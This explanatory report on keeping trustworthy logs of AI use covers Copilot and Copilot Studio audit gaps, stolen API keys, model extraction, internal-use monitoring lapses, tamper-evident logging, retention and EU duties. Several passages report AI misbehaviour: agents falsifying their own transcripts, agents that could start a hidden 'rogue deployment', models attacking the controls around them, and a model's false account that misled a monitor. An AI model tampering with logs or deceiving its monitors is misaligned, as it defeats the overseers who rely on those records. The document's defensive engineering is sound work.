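Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains how to reproduce the fault. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, Copilot did so, but the log did not record the file access. The discoverer found the fault by accident while testing a product that relied on the log, so other users could easily have triggered it too. The log entry seems to have depended on the answer containing a link rather than on Copilot reading the file. A log written by the file store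 would probably have recorded the access.

Microsoft told Pistachio that the full fix would arrive on 17 August. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but did not assign it a public vulnerability number, and said on a call that it had no plans to tell customers. Pistachio says that Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had reported the same problem a year earlier.

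*Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (OECD, 2025) lists no specific harm, but this is weak reassurance because the flaw removed the evidence that would have shown harm. When someone investigates an earlier leak, a missing Copilot log entry does not show that nobody used Copilot to read the file. Customers can take this into account only if they know about the flaw, so Microsoft's silence was a mistake.

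*Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes a similar failure in Microsoft's tool for building agents. Knowles, a researcher at the monitoring company Datadog, performed the actions that Microsoft said it logged, waited 24 hours and searched for the entries. There were none for changing an agent's login settings, turning off its conversation log, sharing it or publishing it. An attacker with editing rights could have removed the login requirement, switched off the conversation log, published the agent and extracted its data anonymously, without the changes or the conversation appearing in the records.

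Microsoft fixed all four by October 2025. In November, two of them were again missing in Knowles's tests, and in March 2026 they still did not appear consistently. Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem. Intermittent faults like this need repeated tests. If an action leaves an entry half the time, a single test has a 50% chance of missing the fault, while five tests have only a 3% chance of all missing it. An operator should repeat the whole set of tests after each update, since a fix can stop working.

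### Stolen keys and copied models

A working log may not reveal a theft if nobody knows what normal use looks like. The NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) recommend collecting the content of queries and their metadata, such as frequency, and comparing them with expected use. METR had trouble making this comparison in March 2026, when a thief used its stolen API key for three weeks.

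METR blames both the noise of large evaluations and its internal dashboard, which did not show all users the requests that the provider had refused for exceeding a rate limit (a cap on how many requests a customer can send in a given time). The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so no unusual bill arrived, and keys of this kind could not have a spending limit.

The stolen use was worth about $29,000 a day, which might not stand out from an organisation's normal use. Suppose normal use averages $50,000 a day with a standard deviation of $30,000. The theft then adds less than one standard deviation on any one day. If daily use varies independently, the standard deviation of a ten-day average is about $9,500, and the theft raises that average by about three times as much. An alarm based on total spending would therefore need about ten days of data to be convincing.

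Matching requests to planned work is much faster. If every legitimate request carries the number of an approved run, a thief's requests will either lack a number or add unexplained traffic to an existing run, and either can be noticed on the first day. METR's staff eventually recognised the theft in a similar way, by realising that the increase did not belong to any evaluation. This log has to include refused requests, because a thief who keeps hitting the rate limit leaves much of the evidence in those refusals.

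A query log would still have shown only part of the intrusion. The attacker had also added an SSH key, a credential for logging in to the server, to keep access. Cancelling the API key alone would not have removed that access, and finding the SSH key required evidence from the server.

Query logs can also reveal model extraction, in which an attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to build a copy of the model. For a very simple model, the attacker needs surprisingly few. Suppose a fraud model multiplies each of 30 numbers describing a payment by a weight, adds a constant *b*, and converts the sum into a probability of fraud, *p*:

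log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₃₀*x*₃₀ + *b*

The attacker chooses the *x* values and reads off *p*, so each query gives one equation, and 31 suitably chosen queries are enough to solve for all 31 unknowns. No sensible rate alarm would go off at so few queries, but their contents might look odd, for example if each payment differed from the last in only one number. If the system returns only "fraud" or "legitimate", the attacker needs many more queries. NCSC suggests giving users such simple answers and keeping the detailed scores for internal audit.

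Copying a large language model takes far more requests, which an attacker can spread over many accounts. A million requests from 1,000 accounts over 30 days come to about 33 per account per day, which is unremarkable. To detect this, the operator has to compare accounts, looking for nearly identical prompts or a shared network address or payment card. According to rud.is (2026), Anthropic is moving toward keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, with the stated aim of detecting misuse spread across several requests. A suspicious pattern can have an innocent explanation, such as a customer testing its own product, so NCSC wants a person who understands the system to review what the software flags.

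### Internal use and evaluation runs

Developers need to keep the same records of model use by their own staff and contractors, and in evaluations, as they keep of public use. Models in these settings often run with fewer safeguards and may be more capable than any on sale, yet internal traffic can have the worst records.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse in filtering and logging reported in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic's safety filters for biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. The lapse lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and involved about 50,000 people. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of content the filters would have flagged.

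Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could do the missing check afterwards. It had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every human message, which identified 1,197 high-risk transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from red-teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The result is reassuring about the 62 but less so about red-teaming. Anthropic wrote that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors, which would have been good cover. If the 30 came from the 378 flagged transcripts, then finding no misuse in them still leaves room, at 95% confidence, for misuse in as many as about 34 of the 378. Reading the other 348 would have taken little work and shown whether any contained misuse.

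On the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes, so detection was a much bigger weakness than response.

For evaluations, Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk runs, including in real time, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had a section on automatic offline monitoring of internal use of Claude Code, its programming agent, but did not consider the human feedback platforms as a source of risk. By the end of August, the company had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents, though "most" does not give the exact share covered.

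Outsiders know even less about how other developers' coverage compares. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR private information about how they monitored internal AI use. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very robust. The companies could redact their information or withdraw without public notice, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. These terms probably made the companies more willing to take part, but they leave the public unable to tell whose logs have gaps.

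In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar asked which period, models and types of evaluation the company's 141,006 reviewed runs covered, and whether the three incidents it had found were the only ones. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth. Readers can learn little about coverage from a count of reviewed runs unless the developer also publishes the total number of runs.

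## Protecting the logs from intruders and from the model itself

Intruders often alter or delete the logs on a machine they have broken into, to delay discovery and hide how they got in. The event-logging guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate developed in 2024 with agencies from other countries has a section on protecting logs from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. Models can tamper with logs too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident had falsified parts of their own transcripts in about 7% of those METR evaluated.

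Planners should therefore assume that an intruder may control the log, as with any other asset. The defences below are in the order an operator should normally build them.

### Keeping the record out of reach

The fraud company should start by writing the log somewhere the program it records cannot reach. If the merchants' assistant keeps its own log inside its container, an agent that gains full control of the container can edit every line. A gateway outside the container can record the same calls, and the agent can influence that record only through the calls it makes.

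OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed in July 2026 affected the logs its graders and monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with METR's figure unless those logs were separate from the transcripts METR examined. If they were, the incident is a good argument for keeping them separate.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, point out that a machine with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted computer can send each log entry there at once. An intruder who breaks into the machine later cannot alter the entries already sent. They mention that Cliff Stoll, who tracked a hacker in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for the same purpose.

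An intruder who takes over the gateway can delete any log entries it has not yet sent to another machine. If the gateway sends entries once a minute, the intruder can delete up to a minute of them, very likely including the ones that recorded the takeover. At ten entries a second and 500 bytes each, sending them immediately uses only 5 kilobytes a second, so there is rarely a good reason to wait.

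Moving the log to another machine achieves little if the same password opens both. The gateway's credential should only be able to add entries, and the people who administer the assistant should not also administer the log store. If an intruder has a 10% chance of stealing each administrator's credential, the chance of stealing both is 1% when the thefts are independent, but close to 10% when both credentials are in the same password store. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from its incident. It recommends several overlapping and independent controls for each security objective, and expects that models may attack the control environment itself.

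Append-only storage limits the damage if an intruder steals the log store's credential. Schneier and Kelsey stress that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, and that preventing it requires a medium nobody can overwrite, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. Cloud providers sell a software equivalent, a lock that blocks deletion of a file until a set date. The company should find out who can remove the lock, because one that any administrator can remove protects mainly against accidents. Even a good lock does not stop an intruder from adding false entries.

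The company also needs a copy of the logs that is controlled by a different organisation, or at least held in a different cloud account. If the two copies differ, the company knows one of them is wrong. To tell which, it needs a hash computed before the difference arose.

An intruder who cannot change old log entries may still stop new ones. The recorder should therefore send a short message at regular intervals, even when nothing happens, and a program elsewhere should raise an alarm when the messages stop. If the recorder sends one message a minute and the network loses 1% of them at random, an alarm set to go off after one missing message would give about 14 false alarms a day. An alarm set to go off after three in a row would give about one every two years (1,440 × 0.01³ = 0.00144 a day), although real network faults tend to last several minutes and would trigger it more often. Each message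 should also include the number of entries sent so far. This exposes an intruder who removes entries on their way to the store, but not one who controls the recorder.

### Hash chains

When these barriers fail, mathematics can still make the tampering visible. In a hash chain, the operator computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is an entry, *h*ᵢ is its hash and H is the hash function. A real hash function such as SHA-256 takes too long to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy function, the last three digits of 37*h* + 11*e* + 5, starting from *h*₀ = 0. The log records three payments that the assistant released, of $120, $950 and $60. An intruder later changes the $950 to $50.

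| Entry | Original amount | Original hash | Altered amount | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 325 | 120 | 325 |
| 2 | 950 | 480 | 50 | 580 |
| 3 | 60 | 425 | 60 | 125 |

If the intruder changes only the amount, anyone who recomputes the second hash gets 580 but finds 480 in the log. If the intruder also replaces 480 with 580, the third hash no longer matches. The intruder therefore has to recompute every hash from the altered entry to the end. A computer can do this very quickly, producing a consistent chain that ends in 125. Only someone who had saved the original final hash, 425, out of the intruder's reach can tell that the chain is false.

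With a hash chain, the operator only has to protect one short number, the latest hash, instead of the whole log. The chain is weakest at its end, because if an intruder deletes the last entry, the earlier ones still form a valid chain. The operator therefore has to send the latest hash to another machine often.

With the toy function, a false entry has about one chance in 1,000 of producing the right hash by luck, and a forger could easily construct one that does. With SHA-256 the chance is about one in 10^77, and nobody has published a practical way to construct a match.

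Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that machines write one another's latest hashes into their own logs. The fraud company's gateway and payment tool could do this every few minutes. To hide a change in one log, an intruder would then have to rewrite the other as well.

### Forward integrity

An intruder who alters a log entry can also recompute its plain hash. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee addressed this problem in *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs* (1997). A log has forward integrity if an intruder who takes over the machine cannot change earlier entries without detection, even with every secret the machine holds at that moment. To achieve this, the machine repeatedly replaces its secret key and destroys the old one.

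Schneier and Kelsey worked out a complete system of this kind. The machine starts with a secret key, *A*₀, and gives a copy to a trusted computer. For each entry, it uses the current key to compute an authentication code, a tag that nobody can produce without the key. The code covers the latest hash in a chain, so it vouches for all the earlier entries too. The machine then replaces the key with a hash of it and erases the old one:

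*A*ⱼ₊₁ = H(*A*ⱼ)

Hash functions are practical to compute in one direction only, so nobody can work back from the new key to the old one.

Suppose an intruder takes over just after the machine has written entry 500 and updated its key. The intruder finds *A*₅₀₁ and can write false entries from 501 onwards. The intruder would need *A*₄₈₀ to forge a code for entry 480, but the machine has erased that key. The trusted computer still has *A*₀, so it can compute every key in turn and check every code. If the intruder had taken over before the key update, entry 500 would have been exposed too.

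The intruder can still delete entries 401 to 500 but cannot replace them, because the keys needed to do so have been erased. Nor can the intruder hide the deletion by ending the log at entry 400, because the trusted computer checks for a closing entry with a valid code. The computer will detect the loss the next time it receives the log, but it cannot restore the deleted entries.

The system also encrypts each entry with a key derived from the current secret, so an intruder cannot read the old entries. This is useful for logs full of customers' prompts. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes the method as requiring little computation.

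Erasing a key can be difficult in practice because a copy may survive in a backup or a memory snapshot. Microsoft once thought that its signing key had leaked this way. The trusted computer is another weakness because it can compute every key and so could forge the whole log. The fraud company can accept that risk if it only wants protection from intruders, but the scheme is not enough for a merchant who distrusts the company.

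### Merkle-tree logs

Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), treat the machine that keeps the log as untrusted. Outside auditors challenge it, and it must return proofs. With a hash chain these proofs are large, because checking one entry requires every hash between that entry and the latest. For a random entry in a log of 80 million, that is 40 million hashes on average, or 800 megabytes.

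A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* explains it with a log of four records. The log program hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and then hashes those two results together to get the tree head. To prove that record 1 is in the log, the program supplies the hash of record 2 and the combined hash of records 3 and 4. The auditor hashes record 1, combines it with these two hashes, and checks that the result matches the tree head.

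A log of four entries therefore needs a proof of two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one hash. Proving that an entry belongs to a log of 2^30 entries, about a billion, takes 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

These 960 bytes cover only the path from the entry to the tree head. Crosby and Wallach's prototype returned about 3,100 bytes for its log of 80 million entries, partly because a complete proof must also connect the entry to the latest version of the log. Even so, this proof is about 260,000 times smaller than the hash-chain proof. The prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when it did not have to compute the signatures itself.

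An auditor also needs to know that existing entries have not changed since the last visit. The auditor keeps the old tree head and asks for a proof containing just enough hashes to compute both the old tree head and the current one. If the computed values match both tree heads, everything in the old log is still in the new one.

A dishonest operator could also fork the log, showing one version to the merchant and another to the bank. Each version passes every check on its own, so to detect the fork, the merchant and the bank have to compare tree heads, or the operator has to publish them where everyone sees the same ones.

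These protections work only if someone audits the log. Crosby and Wallach warn that an operator who knows a tree head will never be audited can tamper freely with the entries it covers. Hiding a break-in may take only one false tree head, which a random sample would probably miss, so auditors should check every tree head. The proofs are short enough to make this practical.

Crosby and Wallach's design also allows an operator to delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted no others.

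### The Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines these methods in a recorder for AI agents. For each action, the recorder stores what the model proposed, which safety rules the system checked, who approved the action, what ran and what changed. It also stores hashes of the documents and programs involved and, if another agent delegated the task, a link to that agent's record.

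The recorder leaves out the chain of thought. The researchers argue that reasoning varies between models and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a model's provider may forbid customers to log it. These are real obstacles, but in one of Anthropic's incidents a monitor would probably have missed the attack without the model's written reasoning. An operator that has the reasoning can store it separately and put its hash in the record.

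The recorder links the entries in a hash chain and puts every 100 of them into a Merkle tree. It then hashes the tree head of each batch, *M*ₜ, together with the result for the previous batch:

*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ, *R*ₜ₋₁)

This 32-byte result and a pointer to the previous result go onto a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly so that no single party can easily rewrite it. The researchers call this step anchoring. None of the log's content goes onto the blockchain.

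To test the recorder, the researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions, including the last two. The table shows how often the checks detected the tampering.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the order | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
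| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The checks raised no false alarms. The hash chain missed changes only to the final entry, as the theory predicts, so its 90% detection rate comes from testing ten positions. If the changed entry were chosen at random, the chain would miss one change in 10,000. But intruders do not choose at random, and the final entry may well be the one that recorded the break-in. The results for the Merkle tree depend on the verifier having a trustworthy copy of the tree head, because an intruder who controls the machine could recompute the head.

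The test mostly confirms that the program does what the mathematics implies. It provides little evidence about real attackers, who might steal the recorder's keys or avoid the recorder.

Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, against 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. The paper presents the totals as the added overhead, but the recorder adds only about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes to what a plain log needs. That delays a half-second tool call by about 0.005%. Roughly one event in 100 took much longer, up to about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder closes a batch and signs a transaction. An operator could run those steps in the background. A replay of 38 events from five runs of a real programming agent showed the same pattern.

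The structured entries also made searching easier. In one simulated incident, a text search of the plain log for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a query on the recorder's fields returned only the relevant entry. An operator can get this benefit without hashes or a blockchain.

Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. The researchers projected these costs from 100 transactions on a test network and assumed fees. An assistant that logs one event a second produces about 31.5 million a year, which would cost about $2.2 million to anchor on the main blockchain and $720 on the cheaper network.

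The batch size also determines how many recent entries an intruder can still rewrite. At one event a second, batches of 10 leave ten seconds of the log unanchored and cost $22.95 per 100,000 events on the cheaper network, while batches of 1,000 leave about 17 minutes unanchored and cost $0.23.

### Is a public blockchain worth it?

Only the anchored version detected forks, but the researchers did not test any way of publishing the tree head without a blockchain. An operator could instead use a public transparency log or a timestamping authority, which signs a hash together with the time. Auditors who exchange tree heads, as Crosby and Wallach propose, would also catch a fork. The test is therefore good evidence for sharing the tree head with outsiders, but weak evidence for using a blockchain to do it.

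Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend public anchoring on a blockchain only for disputes between organisations that never agreed on whom to trust. They consider hash chains and write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and accept that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler when both sides have agreed on an auditor. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log does not by itself remove the need to trust its operator, and lists several alternatives to a blockchain.

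Most operators would get nearly all the benefit of a blockchain by sending each tree head to two outside parties with no common interest, such as an auditor and a large customer. A blockchain is worth considering for agents that act across many companies, because a dispute could involve organisations that have never dealt with each other.

Even then, the parties need to know in advance which blockchain identity belongs to the operator. Otherwise the operator could anchor several versions of the log under different identities and later present the one it preferred. The operator could also delay anchoring to edit the log, so an outside party has to watch for late anchors. If the operator loses the log itself, the anchor shows only that a log existed.

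An investigator may also need to rely on a tree head many years later. In the 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey named the DES cipher and the SHA-1 hash function among the algorithms a secure log could use, and neither is safe today. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This is another reason to make a log's algorithms replaceable.

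The operator should record which algorithm produced each hash so that the algorithm can be replaced later. When an algorithm begins to look weak, the operator can hash the old log again with a stronger one and publish the new tree head. The operator has to do this while forging the old hashes is still impractical. Otherwise, a later investigator could not rule out that someone had replaced the log before it was rehashed.

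### Integrity, truth and completeness

Cryptography can show that nobody has changed a log entry since the recorder wrote it, but not that the entry was true. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that an intruder who controls a machine can make it log anything. If an intruder makes the payment tool log "blocked" for a payment that it released, the hash chain will preserve the false entry just as well as a true one.

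Forward integrity protects only entries written before a takeover, and the log may not show when the takeover happened. If investigators date it to 20 October when it happened on 6 October, they will trust two weeks of entries that the intruder could have written. It is safer to assume the earliest plausible date.

A log can also be incomplete even when it is unaltered and its entries are true. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their recorder. If an action bypasses the recorder, there is no entry to protect, and a reader cannot tell from the log alone that an event is missing from a batch.

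Sequence numbers can expose omissions if something other than the recorder assigns them. Suppose the gateway numbers every request before it reaches the recorder. If the log jumps from request 7731 to 7733, an investigator knows that 7732 is missing. If the recorder assigns the numbers itself, it will give the next number to the next entry it writes, so an omission will leave no gap.

Operators can also match the log against a second source. The fraud company's bank keeps its own record of payments. If the bank lists 212 payments for 3 November and the assistant's log has 211, the company should look for the payment missing from the log. An automatic comparison can cover every payment rather than a sample.

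The same comparison tests whether the entries are true, since the bank's record would show if a payment logged as "blocked" had gone through. An intruder would have to break into the bank as well to defeat this check. A second log on the company's own network is weaker evidence, because the same stolen credential might give access to both.

Many of an agent's actions, such as reading an internal file, leave no trace outside the company. For these, Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can certify which program it is running. An outsider could then check that the gateway ran the published code, instead of trusting the operator's word that it left the recorder on. They have not built this. A stolen certification key would defeat the check, and an agent that found a route around the gateway would still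 leave no entry in the log.

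## Deciding how long to keep logs and who may read them

A log that nobody can delete unnoticed helps investigators, but it also holds what people typed into a model, including things they may want erased. Keeping logs longer preserves more evidence, which matters because people often discover a compromise late. It also costs more and exposes more private text to theft. The law requires some operators to keep logs but forbids them to keep personal data longer than they need it.

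### The cost of storing and searching text

Suppose a provider's models read and write one trillion tokens a day. At 4 bytes per token, that is 4 terabytes of text, or 1 terabyte if compression shrinks it to a quarter. An archive that keeps each day's text for 180 days levels off at 180 terabytes, which costs $3,600 a month at $0.02 per gigabyte per month. Amazon's list price for standard storage in its main US region has long been slightly higher, at $0.023 for the first 50 terabytes and $0.022 for the next 450, which would bring the bill to about $4,000. Keeping a full year of text would cost $7,300 a month at $0.02 per gigabyte.

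Making the archive usable costs more than storing it. The table also includes the cost of two engineers to run the system and a search index for the latest 30 days, which is assumed to be as large as the uncompressed text.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the last 180 days | 180 terabytes at $0.02 per gigabyte | $3,600 |
| Search index for the last 30 days | 120 terabytes on fast disks at $0.08 per gigabyte | $9,600 |
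| Two engineers | $200,000 a year each | $33,300 |

Storage comes to about 8% of the total. A retrospective search with a language model could cost far more than any of these items. The archive holds 180 trillion tokens, so reading it all once would cost $9 million even with a cheap model priced at $0.05 per million tokens. If a simple text filter passed on only 1.9% of the archive, the same share as in Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, the model would cost about $171,000. A provider that budgets only for storage may be unable to afford a search.

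### Logs as a target

In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, open to the internet without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including chat histories, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Anyone who found it could query it from a web browser. Wiz said this access gave full control of the database, so an intruder could have altered the logs as well as read them.

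DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it. Wiz's chief technology officer told Reuters that it was so easy to find that others had probably found it too. The damage was limited because the entries went back only about three weeks, to 6 January. But the secret keys could have let a thief into other systems however short the retention period was.

A stolen log can also help someone attack the model. The NCSC warns that details of a model's design, performance and training data help an adversary prepare an attack. A thief who stole thousands of safety-filter scores from the fraud company's log could learn which wording gets past the filter.

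Doubling the retention period from 180 days to a year roughly doubles what a thief can take at once. Under the earlier illustration, the longer period raises the share of incidents whose start is still on record by about five percentage points if discovery delays average 60 days, and by about 17 if they average 120. The extra half-year is easy to justify for a log line recording that an agent released payment 60417, which would embarrass few people if it leaked, but much harder to justify for a merchant's conversation about debts.

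### Zero retention and the New York Times order

Some business customers avoid the risk through a zero-retention agreement, under which the provider does not store the text of a request after answering it. OpenAI and Anthropic offer such agreements to approved customers. The customer can still keep its own log, which may be all an investigator needs if the customer is attacked.

Logs kept by the customer are little help if the customer is the attacker, because someone who is copying a model or using a stolen key has no reason to keep an honest log and hand it over. A provider that discards each request also cannot detect misuse spread over many requests.

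A provider that keeps text may lose control over when to delete it. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 over the use of its articles. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in the case, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion. OpenAI normally removes a deleted chat within 30 days. The news organisations suing OpenAI wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced their work, and they argued that people who used it to get around a paywall were likely to delete their chats. The order did not affect customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had not stored their text.

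OpenAI objected, but a district judge upheld the order in June. On 9 October 2025 Wang ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new chats, with effect from 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already preserved and continue preserving those from accounts that the news organisations had flagged. The dispute then turned to who could read the logs. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

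OpenAI had told users that a deleted chat would be gone within a month, but it could not keep that promise for chats deleted in the summer of 2025. A published retention period is therefore only what the operator intends to do, and an operator that presents it as a guarantee is misleading its users.

### When engineers could not read the conversations

Restricting who may read logs also has drawbacks, even when there is no attacker. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* dates the first to 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model began reaching servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August made this far more common, and in the worst hour 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days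 after the fault began. The other two faults, both from late August, affected token selection, and one sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

Anthropic's privacy controls limit when engineers can look at conversations, particularly those that users have not reported as feedback. The company says this kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to identify or reproduce the faults, but it blames the delay more on its reliance on noisy evaluations. Staff also struggled to connect complaints with particular changes, because the faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware.

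Unrestricted access to conversations might not have helped much in early August. An engineer who read 100 random Sonnet 4 answers had a 55% chance of seeing at least one from the wrong servers (1 − 0.992^100), and would then have had to distinguish it from an ordinary mistake. Metadata would have been better evidence, since a program can count short requests arriving at long-input servers without anyone reading the conversations. A program can also search answers for stray characters and report only how many it found. Anthropic has since added a test of this kind to its deployment process.

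The third fault was the hardest to study without real conversations, because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The fault was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. To diagnose such a fault, engineers need the actual requests and a record of the conditions under which the servers processed them.

### Keeping evidence with less exposure

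The most useful compromise is to give different records different retention periods. The periods below are illustrative ones for the fraud company's assistant.

| Record | Kept for | What an investigator loses afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots and large files returned by tools | 30 days | Exactly what the agent had in front of it |
| Full text of conversations | 180 days | The sentence that misled the model, and any chance to run a new classifier |
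| Agents' tool calls, results and approvals | 1 year | What the agent did, and who allowed it |
| Times, accounts, model hashes and token counts | 2 years | Who used a particular version of the model |

If the hash chain that protects a log covers the text itself, nobody can check the chain after the text is deleted. The operator can avoid this by storing the text separately and putting only its hash into the chain. The hash should cover both the text and a random number that the operator deletes along with it. Otherwise someone could recover a short deleted message, such as "yes, approve it", by hashing likely guesses until one matched.

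**Redaction** removes names, account numbers and other identifying details before the text enters the log. It is never complete, and a program that recognises 99% of names will leave 100,000 in a log that contains 10 million. Replacing each name with a code preserves more evidence than deleting it, because an investigator can still see that the same person appears in two conversations. A plain hash is a poor code for identifiers such as telephone numbers, because there are only 10 billion ten-digit numbers and a computer that hashes a billion a second will find the right one within ten seconds. The operator needs a hash that depends on a secret key, with the key stored separately from the log.

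Redaction can also delete the clue an investigator is looking for. If a malicious invoice tells an agent to send files to the attacker's email address, a program that removes email addresses will remove that one too. The operator could exempt text that came from documents and websites, but such text often contains personal details.

**Encryption with two-person release** keeps the full text but requires two people to open it. Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key is 7 and all arithmetic wraps around at 11, like a clock with 11 hours. The operator picks a random number, say 4, and gives three people the values of the line 7 + 4*x* at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 0, 4 and 8. Any two of these values determine the line, and so the key, but a single value is compatible with every possible key. Real systems use much larger numbers.

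Sharing the key among three people also guards against losing it. If each holder has a 5% chance of losing a share in a given year, independently of the others, a system that needs both of two shares has an almost 10% chance of losing the archive that year, compared with 0.7% for a system that needs any two of three.

Encrypting the logged text loses no evidence as long as the key survives, but it delays access. A classifier cannot scan encrypted text, so the key holders must unlock the archive for a retrospective search even if only a program will read it. Using a separate key for each day limits how much they have to unlock. It also makes deletion easier, since destroying a day's key makes every copy of that day's text unreadable, including forgotten backups.

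**Privacy-preserving summaries** let staff study how people use a model without reading individual conversations. Anthropic described such a system, Clio, in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see only groups above a minimum size. This works for studying common behaviour but hides rare events. The six break-in runs in Anthropic's original search, for example, would fall below any sensible minimum. A model's false account of its own actions can also mislead the summarising model, as happened with Anthropic's offline monitor.

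A **legal hold** suspends deletion of records that a court case or investigation may need. It cannot recover records the operator has already deleted, so the operator still needs a retention period. The order against OpenAI was an unusually broad hold. An operator whose software can suspend deletion for one account, model or range of dates can more easily offer a court a narrower hold.

Whatever the method, the operator needs a rule about who may read the logs. The fraud company could let its engineers see metadata freely and let automated classifiers read the full text. An employee would have to record a reason before opening a conversation and, unless a customer had reported it, get a second employee's agreement. A separate log should record each reading, because staff who can browse private conversations unobserved are also a risk.

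### Retention duties in Europe

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems most strictly, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 12, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 12 Record-keeping*, requires these systems to be able to record events that help to identify risks, monitor the system after its release and supervise its operation. It does not expressly require recording the text of inputs and outputs, so metadata may be enough for some systems. The requirements for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, are more specific. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) lists them as the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it.

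According to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49) — High-risk AI systems*, Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Providers are the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name. Article 26(6), in the European Commission's *Article 26*, sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both articles allow for exceptions in other laws, particularly those on data protection.

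None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but a few days earlier the European Union postponed them in a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The fraud company may never be covered, because the Act's high-risk category includes credit scoring but excludes financial fraud detection.

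The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and the Omnibus leaves it in force. It requires organisations to collect only the personal data their purpose needs and to keep it no longer than necessary, but it sets no number of days. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats the six months as a legal baseline for retention schedules, which is reasonable for high-risk systems once the duty begins. Until then, an operator has to justify its logs on other grounds, most naturally a legitimate interest in security, which the GDPR recognises. A written estimate of discovery delays would justify them much better than a round number.

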